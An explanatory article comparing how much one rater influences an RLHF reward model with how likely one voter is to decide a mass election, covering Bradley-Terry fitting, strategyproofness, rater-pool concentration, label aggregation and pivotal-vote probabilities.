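# The influence of one rater in a small AI annotation pool and of one voter in a mass election

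## How comparisons and ballots become an outcome

Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, pay people called raters to judge the models' answers, then train the models on those judgments. A few dozen raters have often supplied most of the judgments in a published dataset, whereas a national election draws on millions of voters. Both use an aggregation rule to combine individual judgments into an outcome. An election counts ballots, while an AI developer fits a scoring model to the raters' judgments. How much one person can change the outcome depends on both the number of participants and the rule.

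### One comparison through RLHF

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions rather than just continue a text. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly.

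Suppose a user asks a language model whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and the model generates two responses. Response A answers directly and adds a warning, while response B declines and sends the user to a pharmacist. The rater picks A. This choice is one comparison, and it doesn't show how much better A is. Raters often order more than two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

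The reward model is usually a language model too, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of text. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at −0.5, the difference is 2, and the probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.88. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would give the same 0.88, because only the difference enters the formula.

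Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Here the rater picked A, which already had a probability of 0.88, so the penalty is only 0.13 and the correction is small. If the rater had picked B, the penalty would have been 2.13, and the correction to the score difference would have been about seven times as large. So a comparison that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that confirms them, at least in a single training step. Steps that fit other raters' comparisons may well undo the change.

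The last stage needs no raters. The language model generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the strength of that penalty determines how much a given score difference affects the model's responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an idealised case in which training reaches its optimum: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens. If two responses start out equally likely and differ by 0.5 in score, the higher-scoring one ends up with about 62%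 of their combined probability when $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% when $\beta = 10$. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a small error in the scores can cause a large difference in behaviour.

According to Lambert, RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training, alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, to set the reward. He associates the preference stage mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. A rater's comparisons therefore shape only part of a current model's behaviour. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

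### One ballot through a majority election

A ballot affects the outcome in fewer steps than a rater's comparison does. In a majority election between two candidates, a voter marks candidate A, officials add one to A's total, and the candidate with the larger total wins.

Suppose 1,001 people vote. If the other 1,000 split 500 to 500, the remaining ballot decides the winner, and the voter who casts it is pivotal. With any other split, such as 501 to 499, that ballot changes the margin but not the winner. With millions of voters, an exact tie among everyone else is very unlikely.

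Majority voting treats all voters alike, so if two voters swap their ballots before handing them in, the result stays the same. This property is called anonymity in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. Each of the 1,001 voters has a share of 1/1,001.

With two candidates, majority voting is also strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their preference. An extra ballot for B either leaves the result unchanged or shifts it towards B, so someone who wants A to win never does better by voting for B, however the others vote.

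### How the two procedures differ

Officials count a ballot once, towards one winner, but a comparison changes a reward model that developers then apply to prompts nobody rated. The rater who preferred the direct answer about medicines probably also slightly raises the scores of direct answers about alcohol or sleeping pills, and perhaps about legal questions. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model has to generalise to responses no rater has seen, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to the wider population of users.

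This spread happens because a single set of parameters produces every score. For the same reason, other people's comparisons on other prompts change the score of the response that this rater judged. Halpern and colleagues describe a mathematical result showing that, with a simple (linear) reward model, every rater can prefer one response to another and the fitted scores can still rank the pair in the wrong order, which could never happen with a majority count. Unanimity is rare in practice, according to the survey, so the result matters mainly as proof that fitting a reward model differs from counting votes on each pair.

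Voters in an election all answer one question, while raters mostly answer different ones. Ouyang and colleagues report that only one rater labelled most of their comparisons, because further labels cost money. Their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second rater would quite often have chosen differently. An electorate can outvote a dissenting voter directly, but a dissenting rater usually faces no opposing vote on the same pair, and other raters can only counteract the choice through comparisons on similar prompts. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each prompt to a jury of raters and combining their rankings under an explicit voting rule before training any reward model on them, which would bring RLHF closer to an election.

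Raters also lack the equal shares that voters have. Each voter casts one ballot, but raters may complete very different numbers of comparisons, and a rater who completes ten times as many as a colleague has roughly ten times the share. The standard fitting procedure is still anonymous because it does not use raters' identities. If two raters swapped all their completed comparisons, the reward model would be the same.

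The influence of a voter and that of a rater are also awkward to measure on one scale. Almost every ballot leaves the winner unchanged and a very rare one changes the winner, so the natural measure of a voter's influence is the probability of being pivotal. A reward model's scores move smoothly, and almost every comparison alters the model slightly while hardly any alters it drastically, so the natural measure of a rater's influence is the size of the shift.

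### Influence, incentive and damage

People who worry about a powerful rater or a powerful voter may have any of three quantities in mind.

- **Influence** is how much the outcome changes when one person's reports change and everyone else's stay fixed.
- **The incentive to misreport** is how much a person gains, by that person's own lights, from giving a report that differs from their true judgment instead of an honest one.
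- **Damage** is how much worse the outcome becomes because of one person's reports, by some standard other than that person's wishes, such as the interests of the model's users.

A person's influence on an outcome and their incentive to misreport a preference do not necessarily rise and fall together. In a committee of three that chooses between two options by majority, a member decides the outcome when the other two split. If those two are each equally likely to favour either option, and choose independently, they split half the time. The member is therefore far more likely to be decisive than a voter in a mass election, but still has no reason to lie, because majority voting between two options is strategyproof for a group of any size.

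A rater can also gain by lying even with almost no influence on the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 while two others each give it a 6, under a rule that takes the average. An honest report produces an average of 5, while a report of 0 produces 4, which is closer to the 3 that the rater considers right. If 999 others give a 6 instead of two, the honest average is 5.997 and the dishonest one is 5.994. The rater still does slightly better by lying, provided that lying has no downside.

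Damage also depends on what is at stake between the possible outcomes. The pivotal committee member does little harm when the options are two equally accurate answers that differ in tone, but may do a lot when one answer contains a dangerous dose. An honest rater with poor judgment about medicines can lower the quality of a reward model just as a dishonest one can.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

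Under majority voting, honesty is guaranteed to be a voter's best strategy only when there are two candidates. Suppose 100 people vote under plurality rule, in which the candidate with the most first choices wins and a coin toss settles ties. Forty-five vote for A, 45 for B and nine for C. The last voter likes C best, then B, then A. If this voter honestly votes for C, a coin toss decides between A and B. Voting for B instead makes B win outright, which this voter prefers to the coin toss.

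One might hope that a cleverer rule would remove the temptation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in the 1970s, that none does. Their theorem covers any rule that takes people's rankings of the options and picks a single winner without using chance, where people may hold any ranking whatever. It has two further conditions:

- at least three different options can win, given suitable ballots;
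- there is no dictator, meaning no person whose top choice among those options wins regardless of what everyone else reports.

Under any such rule, there is at least one situation in which somebody gets a result they like better by submitting a false ranking.

Dropping a condition can remove the incentive to lie. With two options, majority voting is strategyproof. A dictator gets their preferred result by reporting it, so they gain nothing by lying. Restricting the rankings people may hold can also work. If the outcome is a number and each person wants it as close as possible to their own ideal, taking the median of the reports is strategyproof, as Conitzer and colleagues note. In their example, the median stays at 6 whether the dissatisfied rater reports 3 or 0.

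A rater picks the better of two responses, but RLHF uses that comparison to help score a practically unlimited set of possible responses, so the two-candidate guarantee does not carry over. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does, by how often people prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. With three or more responses and a fixed way of breaking ties, the theorem applies to picking the Borda winner, so some raters will sometimes have reason to misreport. Actual RLHF departs from the theorem's setting because raters submit comparisons instead of full rankings and the trained model produces a range of responses with different probabilities. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect opportunities for manipulation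 in RLHF, but it does not prove that a particular system contains them.

The result also shows only that someone can gain by lying in at least one situation, not how often such situations arise. A rule fails the test of strategyproofness whether lying helps in one set of ballots out of a billion or in half of them. The gain may be large or trivial, and the person may have no way to recognise the opportunity. Conitzer and colleagues point out that incentives to manipulate may weaken when voters do not know the others' preferences or the rule in use, but add that one often cannot count on such ignorance.

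## How many people supply the comparisons and how unequal their shares are

A rater's share of a dataset depends on how many other people worked on it and how evenly they split the work. The most detailed published figures come from models that OpenAI and Anthropic built in 2021 and 2022, so they may be a poor guide to current practice.

### Documented pools

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. An equal split would have given each contractor about 2.5% of the work. The researchers write that the training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly these contractors and themselves, and not with broader human values. As a preliminary check, they asked new raters, who had supplied no training data, to compare InstructGPT with the older GPT-3. The new raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original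 contractors did, so the overall improvement at least did not depend on the original contractors' particular tastes.

WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering, had a much less even split. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that 10 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork supplied about 25% of the data and 46 people from the data company Surge AI supplied about 75%. The top five contributors supplied around half. These percentages cover both about 6,200 demonstrations, in which a person used the browser to answer a question, and about 21,500 comparisons, so the top five may have made somewhat more or less than half of the comparisons.

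A WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15, so the whole dataset would have taken roughly 5,100 hours. If five people did half of that, each worked around 500 hours, or three months full time. New raters went through a paid trial and a detailed instruction document, and a developer who has found and trained a good rater will want to keep them busy, which helps explain the unequal shares.

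Anthropic's data for an assistant it described in 2022 was also concentrated, at least for a while. The company recruited raters mostly through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. At one point, its most prolific raters, roughly 20 people, accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic assessed how sophisticated and varied their writing was, kept working with a select group, and hired more people through Upwork. The workforce changed during the project, so these figures apply to that point in the collection, not to the finished set of about 160,000 comparisons.

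Some research datasets draw on more people. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 227 raters in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, or about 184 labels per person on average. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses two other datasets, in which people give scores instead of choosing between responses. PluriHarms, from 2026, has 100 raters who score how harmful a prompt is. PRISM, from 2024, has at least 1,396, the number whose consistency the paper could test. PRISM is the largest pool mentioned here and is about the size of a large village's electorate.

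### The effective number of raters

A headcount treats someone who made 3,000 comparisons and someone who made 30 as equals. The effective number of raters corrects for this. If $s_i$ is the share of rater $i$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the probability that the same person made two comparisons drawn at random, with replacement, from the dataset. If $N$ raters each made the same number of comparisons, that probability is $1/N$, so the effective number of raters is $N$. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament, where two large parties and eight tiny ones behave more like two parties than ten.

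WebGPT's published figures do not give each person's share, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose the top five supplied exactly 10% each and the other 51 people split the remaining half equally, at about 0.98% each. Then

$$\sum_i s_i^2 = 5 \times 0.1^2 + 51 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{51}\right)^2 \approx 0.050 + 0.005 = 0.055$$

and the effective number is about 18, compared with a headcount of 56. The top five account for nearly all of the sum, so the exact number of people in the tail hardly matters. If the other half of the data had come from 500 people instead of 51, the effective number would have risen only to about 20.

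Eighteen is also the highest effective number that these figures allow. For a fixed total, the sum of squared shares is smallest when the shares are equal, so any inequality among the top five, or among the other 51, lowers the effective number. If the top five had supplied 20%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 6%, it would have been about 15. Without the detail about the top five, the estimate would have been much higher, since 10 people sharing a quarter of the data equally and 46 sharing the rest equally gives an effective number of 54.

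The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the effective number of raters in Anthropic's pool at the time Anthropic picked out its busiest raters. If 20 people supplied 80% of the data, their squared shares add up to at least 0.032, so the effective number is at most 31, however many others supplied the remaining 20%.

| Dataset | Headcount | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | 56 | 18 |
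| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 | about 40 |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022), at one stage | more than 20 | about 31 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 227 |
| PRISM (2024), testable raters only | 1,396 | 1,396 |
| PluriHarms (2026) | 100 | 100 |

Where the two columns match, the ceiling assumes an equal split of the comparisons, and the true value could be well below it. WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant have lower ceilings because their developers published some information about concentration. Their data may not have been more concentrated than that of the other datasets.

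The effective number measures only concentration. Eighteen people with the same background who follow the same instructions may act as a bloc, while the judgments of 18 people who disagree will partly cancel out. A rater's share of the comparisons also doesn't by itself determine their influence, because the effect of 10% of the comparisons on a reward model depends on the other 90%.

### What developers disclose now

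Few comparable figures exist for current commercial models. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One reason is that data vendors' default contract terms often prohibit buyers from publishing the data they bought. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a 2026 paper on what raters' judgments are for, developers' technical reports often give only partial justification, or none, for their choices about raters, including how many to hire, whether they should represent the wider population, and whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers.

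Public datasets can lack the necessary information too. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried to compare groups of raters in four datasets but could do so in only two. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 contains combined scores without rater identities, so outsiders can't work out how much of it came from any one person. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judged the same item.

Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. Some applications also show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better. Depending on the application, developers use this feedback to train the model or only to measure it. If a developer trains on clicks from millions of users, its effective number of raters could be far higher than any in the table.

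In AI feedback, a language model replaces the person who judges which of two responses is better. Lambert writes that many new teams skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or an existing reward model, because human comparisons are expensive and slow to organise. Nobody outside the leading developers knows how far AI comparisons have replaced human ones in their latest models. Human work has also moved towards writing prompts and difficult tasks.

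Suppose an AI judge supplied 80% of the comparisons and people with WebGPT's shares supplied the rest. The busiest people would then each supply 2% of the total instead of 10%. If the judge counts as a single rater, however, the data becomes more concentrated, and the effective number of raters for the whole dataset falls to about 1.6.

An AI judge also doesn't reflect all people equally. Jha tested three mid-sized open models on MultiPref, which has labels from ordinary crowdworkers and from screened experts. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers, by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown. The output format, a seemingly trivial setting, had a larger effect. When Jha asked one judge to answer with a bare code instead of a small structured record, and changed nothing else, its verdict moved from response A to response B on 146 of 500 items. An engineer who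 picks an output format for an AI judge may alter more labels than any one human rater could supply.

### Weight per comparison, weight per person, and caps

Even when the split of the work is known, a developer can change each rater's share before training. Under the standard procedure, a rater who makes $n_i$ of the $N$ comparisons has a share of $n_i/N$. A developer could instead average the fitting penalties for each rater and then average across the $R$ raters, which gives each rater a share of $1/R$, the closest equivalent to one person, one vote.

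Under this rule, each of WebGPT's top five raters would drop from 10% to 1.8%, and the other 51 would rise from about 1% to 1.8%. The effective number of raters would rise from 18 to the full 56. But comparisons would no longer count equally, which lowers the effective number of comparisons, calculated by applying the same formula to their individual weights. Nakano and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons. If those were split among raters in the same way as the full dataset, equal weight per person would reduce their effective number to about 9,600, and the developer would lose 40% of the statistical value of some expensive data.

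Giving each person equal weight also gives more weight to each comparison from an occasional rater. Someone who completed 32 tasks would get the same share as someone who completed 2,800, so each of the occasional rater's comparisons would count almost 90 times as much. That may be fair to individuals, but it is a poor way to limit mistakes, and it lets somebody with a second account double their share with an afternoon's work.

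Capping each person's contribution makes raters' shares more equal, but applying the cap after collection wastes work. If WebGPT's developers had accepted no more than 5% of the original dataset from any one person, they would have discarded half of what the top five raters supplied, or a quarter of all the data. Each of those five would then have held 6.7% of what remained, and the effective number of raters would have risen from 18 to 32. At 10 minutes per comparison, the discarded quarter represents about 900 hours of work. Developers who set the cap before collection starts can give those hours to other raters, provided that they can find enough good ones.

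When building InstructGPT at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from any one user ID. This cap limited how much a single customer could influence the set of questions, but not how many answers a single rater could judge.

Two raters who complete the same number of comparisons can also end up with different shares because they worked at different times. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems.

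### When stated strength decides what counts

Many interfaces ask raters how much better the preferred response is. Anthropic's early interface did this on a scale with no midpoint. The company kept a comparison only if the rater's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. In training, it used only which response the rater preferred and gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

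This rule gives confident raters larger shares. If two raters each complete 1,000 comparisons, and the cautious one picks the weakest option 40% of the time while the decisive one picks it 10% of the time, training uses 600 comparisons from the cautious rater and 900 from the decisive one. A 50–50 split of the work becomes a 40–60 split of the data, even if the decisive rater's judgment is no better.

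The rule also lets raters get a comparison counted by overstating their preference. A rater who only slightly prefers response A can state a somewhat stronger preference, and the comparison enters the dataset with the same weight as any other because the procedure discards the strength afterwards. Voters have no reason to exaggerate in this way, since a lukewarm supporter's vote already counts as much as an enthusiast's.

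Other developers have handled weak preferences differently. Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" and "better" into one category and kept ties, counting a tie as a 50% chance of winning for each answer. Under their method, a rater gained nothing by exaggerating an existing preference, although an indifferent rater could still have more effect by picking a side. Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, so an undecided rater ends up with a smaller share of the comparisons.

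Some training methods give a comparison more weight when the rater states a stronger preference. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an extension of Nvidia's dataset that adds direct comparisons, raters chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which count as 1, 2 and 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried multiplying the penalty for each comparison by this number, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". The resulting reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 91.5 for the unweighted version. A developer may well want that improvement, but the weighting gives raters a reason to exaggerate, at least where one person's label determines the strength.

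Researchers have also proposed adjusting raters' weights over time to reward honest reports, which would make each rater's share depend on their past reports.

### Several labels on one comparison

Asking several people about the same pair limits what any of them can do. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the vendor sent each pair to between three and five raters. Wang and colleagues then processed the labels in four steps:

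1. They found the three labels closest to one another and set aside the others.
2. They removed the pair if those three labels spanned more than two points on the scale, which runs from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better) and has no option for a tie.
3. They averaged the three labels and rounded to the nearest whole number.
4. They removed the pair if the result was zero.

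A dissenting rater's effect under this procedure depends on how many colleagues judged the same pair. Suppose only three raters judge a pair. Two consider response 2 slightly better and report 1, while the third considers response 1 slightly better and reports −1. The average is one third, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. A stronger dissent of −2 or −3 also removes it, because the labels then span too many points. A pair with exactly three labels survives only if all three raters favour the same response, so a single dissenter can remove the pair but can't reverse the verdict. If a fourth rater also reports 1 in the original example, the procedure sets the dissenting label aside and keeps the pair, so the dissenter has no effect.

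A rater can similarly change a pair's weight by exaggerating. If all three raters slightly prefer response 2, their labels average 1. If one of them reports 3 instead, the average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, and the pair counts twice as much under the weighted penalty. With a fourth rater who also reports 1, the procedure drops the exaggerated label and the weight stays at 1. Dropping outliers therefore offers no protection with three labels but a good deal with four, as long as most raters agree.

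Wang and colleagues removed 10% of pairs because the labels were too far apart, and 22% had an average of zero. Agreement was 0.49 for the raw labels and 0.88 for the final set, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers regard the increase as a sign of better reliability, but it is partly a result of the procedure, since removing disagreements increases measured agreement.

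How much this matters depends on why raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's examples. If most of these disagreements are mistakes, discarding them loses little useful information. If they are real differences of opinion, the procedure most reduces the influence of people with minority views, because their labels either lose to the majority or cause the pair to be removed. These people end up with a smaller share of the training data than others who did the same amount of work.

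### Removing raters

Developers can also remove all of a rater's work, and they can have good reason to. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a PRISM rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. A model could probably learn little about the rater's values from those scores.

They then tested what would happen if developers filtered out inconsistent raters, using the harm scores in PluriHarms, which run from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five scored prompts, they divided the variation in the rater's scores within the theme by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme does not help predict the rater's scores. They called raters above the median ratio inconsistent and those below it consistent.

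The consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the inconsistent half, so filtering by consistency also selects for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated a small pool by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and taking the majority verdict. They did this with all the raters, with only the consistent half, and with only the inconsistent half. Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

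The appendix suggests that removing inconsistent raters changed fewer than 18.6% of the verdicts. It reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts with only consistent raters and on 11 with only inconsistent ones. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the combined 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the dataset has around 150 prompts, the headline figure combines the results of two opposite filters, and removing inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts.

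The experiment has other limits. The filter removed half the pool, far more than a developer would lose by dismissing a few careless people. A rater who draws real distinctions within a theme, for example between asking how grooming works and asking how to do it, may also score as less consistent than one who rates every prompt in the theme equally harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and similar traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use these traits to screen for it when hiring.

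When a developer removes half of 100 raters with equal shares, each remaining rater's share rises from 1% to 2%. If the removed raters were more permissive as a group, the verdicts also become stricter. Whoever sets the filter can therefore shift the outcome more than any single rater can.

Choosing which kind of people to hire has a similar effect. Jha found that crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Jha considers this a minimum, because comparisons on which each group agrees internally are probably easier. When Jha used the labels to rank six language models, though, both groups' labels produced the same order, so many of the reversals cancelled out in the averages. Jha suspects that the choice of group affects reward models more than rankings, because reward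 models learn from individual labels, but did not test this.

### Unequal votes

In a one-person, one-vote election, the effective number of voters equals the number of people who vote. Officials reject ballots that voters filled in incorrectly, but they don't discard valid ones for being inconsistent with the voter's earlier choices or too different from other people's.

Many electoral systems nevertheless weight people unequally through geography. Each American state elects two senators, although California had about 68 times as many residents as Wyoming in the 2020 census. The Electoral College, which chooses the president, is less unequal. Wyoming has three electors, one for every 192,000 residents, and California has 54, one for every 732,000. By that measure, a resident of Wyoming has 3.8 times the weight of a Californian.

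Treating this ratio as a simple vote weight allows a comparison with raters, though it ignores that most states award their electors as a block. If no voter has more than 3.8 times the weight of another, the effective number of voters is at least 66% of the headcount, or 99 million out of 150 million, however the weights are distributed. WebGPT had 56 raters, and their effective number was at most 33% of that. The most heavily weighted American voter would have at most about one 39-millionth of the total weight, while WebGPT's top five raters each supplied, on average, a tenth of the comparisons.

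## How likely one ballot is to decide a mass election

The chance that one ballot decides an election depends on how likely the other voters are to split evenly, so it can't be calculated from the voter's share of the electorate. Published estimates for large elections range from 1 in several thousand to 1 in a number with thousands of digits, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how the other people vote.

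### The coin-flip model

Suppose $N$ other people vote in a two-candidate election, where $N$ is even, and each of them picks A or B as if by tossing a fair coin. There are $2^N$ equally likely ways for them to vote. Two other voters tie half the time, as in the committee of three. With four, 6 of the 16 ways are ties. For large $N$, Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for factorials, gives

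$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{1}{2^N}\binom{N}{N/2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

With 100 million other voters, the chance that one ballot decides the election is about 1 in 12,500. This is surprisingly high because the chance falls only tenfold when the electorate grows a hundredfold.

If each voter picks A with a known probability $p$ that may differ from one half, the formula gains an extra factor, $(4p(1-p))^{N/2}$. When $p$ is 0.51, this factor is 0.9996 raised to the 50-millionth power, which reduces the chance of a tie to about 1 in $10^{8{,}700}$. Owen and Grofman show in *To vote or not to vote* that the chance falls exponentially with the square of the distance from an even split.

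The model behaves this way because 100 million independent choices average out almost perfectly. The standard deviation of A's share is 0.005 percentage points, so when $p$ is 0.51, an even split is 200 standard deviations from the expected result. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, points out that two well-known and very different answers come from this model. In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf set $p$ to exactly one half and got the square-root formula. In 2011, the philosopher Jason Brennan set $p$ to about 50.5% for an election the size of the 2004 presidential race and got 1 in $10^{2{,}659}$.

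Neither answer fits real elections. If 100 million people voted by tossing coins, the margin would be under 20,000 votes about 95% of the time. In the 2000 US presidential election, one of the closest in modern history, the popular-vote margin was about 540,000. Against Brennan's version, Ord cites the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where about 2.5 million people voted and control of the upper house depended on a tied result in one province.

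*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the square-root rule on election results. Under that rule, percentage margins would shrink as electorates grow, in proportion to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5. For presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. It was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 for American state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections. Big elections are therefore only slightly closer, in percentage terms, than small ones.

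The three researchers explain this by the fact that voters move together. A recession or a scandal shifts millions of votes in the same direction, and a larger electorate does not cancel that out. To check this, they took presidential results by congressional district, removed the national swing from each election and shuffled the districts at random into artificial states. The best-fitting power was then −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model predicts, so the model would work in a country without shared swings.

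### Using a forecast instead

A better approach starts from what people know before an election, which is a forecast with a margin of error. Suppose a forecaster expects A to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and describes the uncertainty with a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The height of the curve at 50%, called the density, is

$$f(0.5) = \frac{1}{0.03\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.02}{0.03}\right)^2} \approx 10.6$$

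This means that A's share has about a 1.06% chance of landing between 49.95% and 50.05%. With 100 million other voters, that narrow band contains 100,000 possible vote totals, all about equally likely, and one of them is the exact tie. Dividing 1.06% by 100,000 gives a chance of about 1 in 9.4 million. In general,

$$P(\text{pivotal}) \approx \frac{f(0.5)}{N}$$

Gelman and his co-authors use the same forecast for an election with 10,000 voters. They print a much lower answer, $1.84/N$, but their formula puts the forecast 5 points from an even split instead of 2.

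The coin-flip model is a special case of this formula. Replacing the standard deviation of 3 points with 0.005 points, and centring the curve on 50%, gives 1 in 12,500 again. The difference between the two approaches is the width of the curve, and a wide curve makes the answer far less sensitive to where the centre is. With 100 million other voters, the chances are roughly:

| Expected share for A | Coin-flip model, $p$ known exactly | Forecast with a standard deviation of 3 points |
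|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 7.5 million |
| 51% | 1 in $10^{8{,}700}$ | 1 in 8 million |
| 52% | 1 in $10^{34{,}800}$ | 1 in 9.4 million |
| 55% | 1 in $10^{218{,}000}$ | 1 in 30 million |

The rule that the chance of casting a decisive vote is inversely proportional to the number of voters goes back to Good and Mayer's *Estimating the Efficacy of a Vote* (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild's *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981). They kept the coin tosses but made the coin's bias uncertain. With more than a modest number of voters, uncertainty about the bias affects A's share far more than the randomness of the tosses does, so the spread of that share hardly depends on $N$.

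### Switching, staying home and recounts

The figure of 1 in 9.4 million compares voting for A with voting for B, a choice that decides the election if the other voters tie. Voting for A instead of staying home has half that effect, or about 1 in 19 million in this example. If the others tie and a supporter of A stays home, a coin toss decides the election, so voting raises A's chance of winning only from one half to one. If the number of other voters is odd, a ballot can turn a one-vote loss for A into a tie, which raises A's chance from zero to one half.

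Published estimates use both conventions. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) compare voting with staying home and suggest $10/N$ as a reasonable probability for close elections. They find it hard to imagine a forecast precise enough to raise that probability above $25/N$.

Edlin and his co-authors argue that the estimate holds even if a near-tie leads to recounts and lawsuits. They are answering the common objection that, because of these disputes, one vote never decides a large election. Suppose A's chance of winning after a recount rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the first count moves from 500 votes behind to 500 ahead. One more vote for A then adds a thousandth to A's chance at each of a thousand possible counts, which gives the same total as adding 1 at a single count.

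When a reader argued that hackers were far more likely than any single voter to decide an election, Gelman (2016) answered that even a generous allowance for this would lower a chance of 1 in a million to perhaps 0.9 in a million. That seems right if fraud changes the count by a fixed number of votes. If someone adds 5,000 false votes for B, the count is tied when A leads by 5,000 honest votes, and one more honest vote can still decide the result. Gelman's answer would be wrong if cheats could pick the winner of every close race regardless of the count.

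### Estimates for presidential elections

American presidential elections need an extra step, because nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, had already used forecasting models to estimate the chance of a decisive vote. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did so for the 2008 election, using state forecasts from a week before polling day. For each state, they multiplied two probabilities:

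- the probability that a candidate needs the state's electors to win;
- the probability that the state's vote is tied in that event.

An average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest, at about 1 in 10 million, in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. Roughly 131 million people voted, so the average chance was a little over $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of voters.

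Pierre-Antoine Kremp, who ran an open-source election forecast, repeated the calculation for 2016. He simulated the election many times and counted how often the other states left neither candidate with a majority. Within those simulations, he used the average and spread of each state's margin to estimate the chance of a tie.

| State in 2016 | Chance that its electors are critical | Chance of a tie, if they are | Chance that one vote decides the presidency |
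|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
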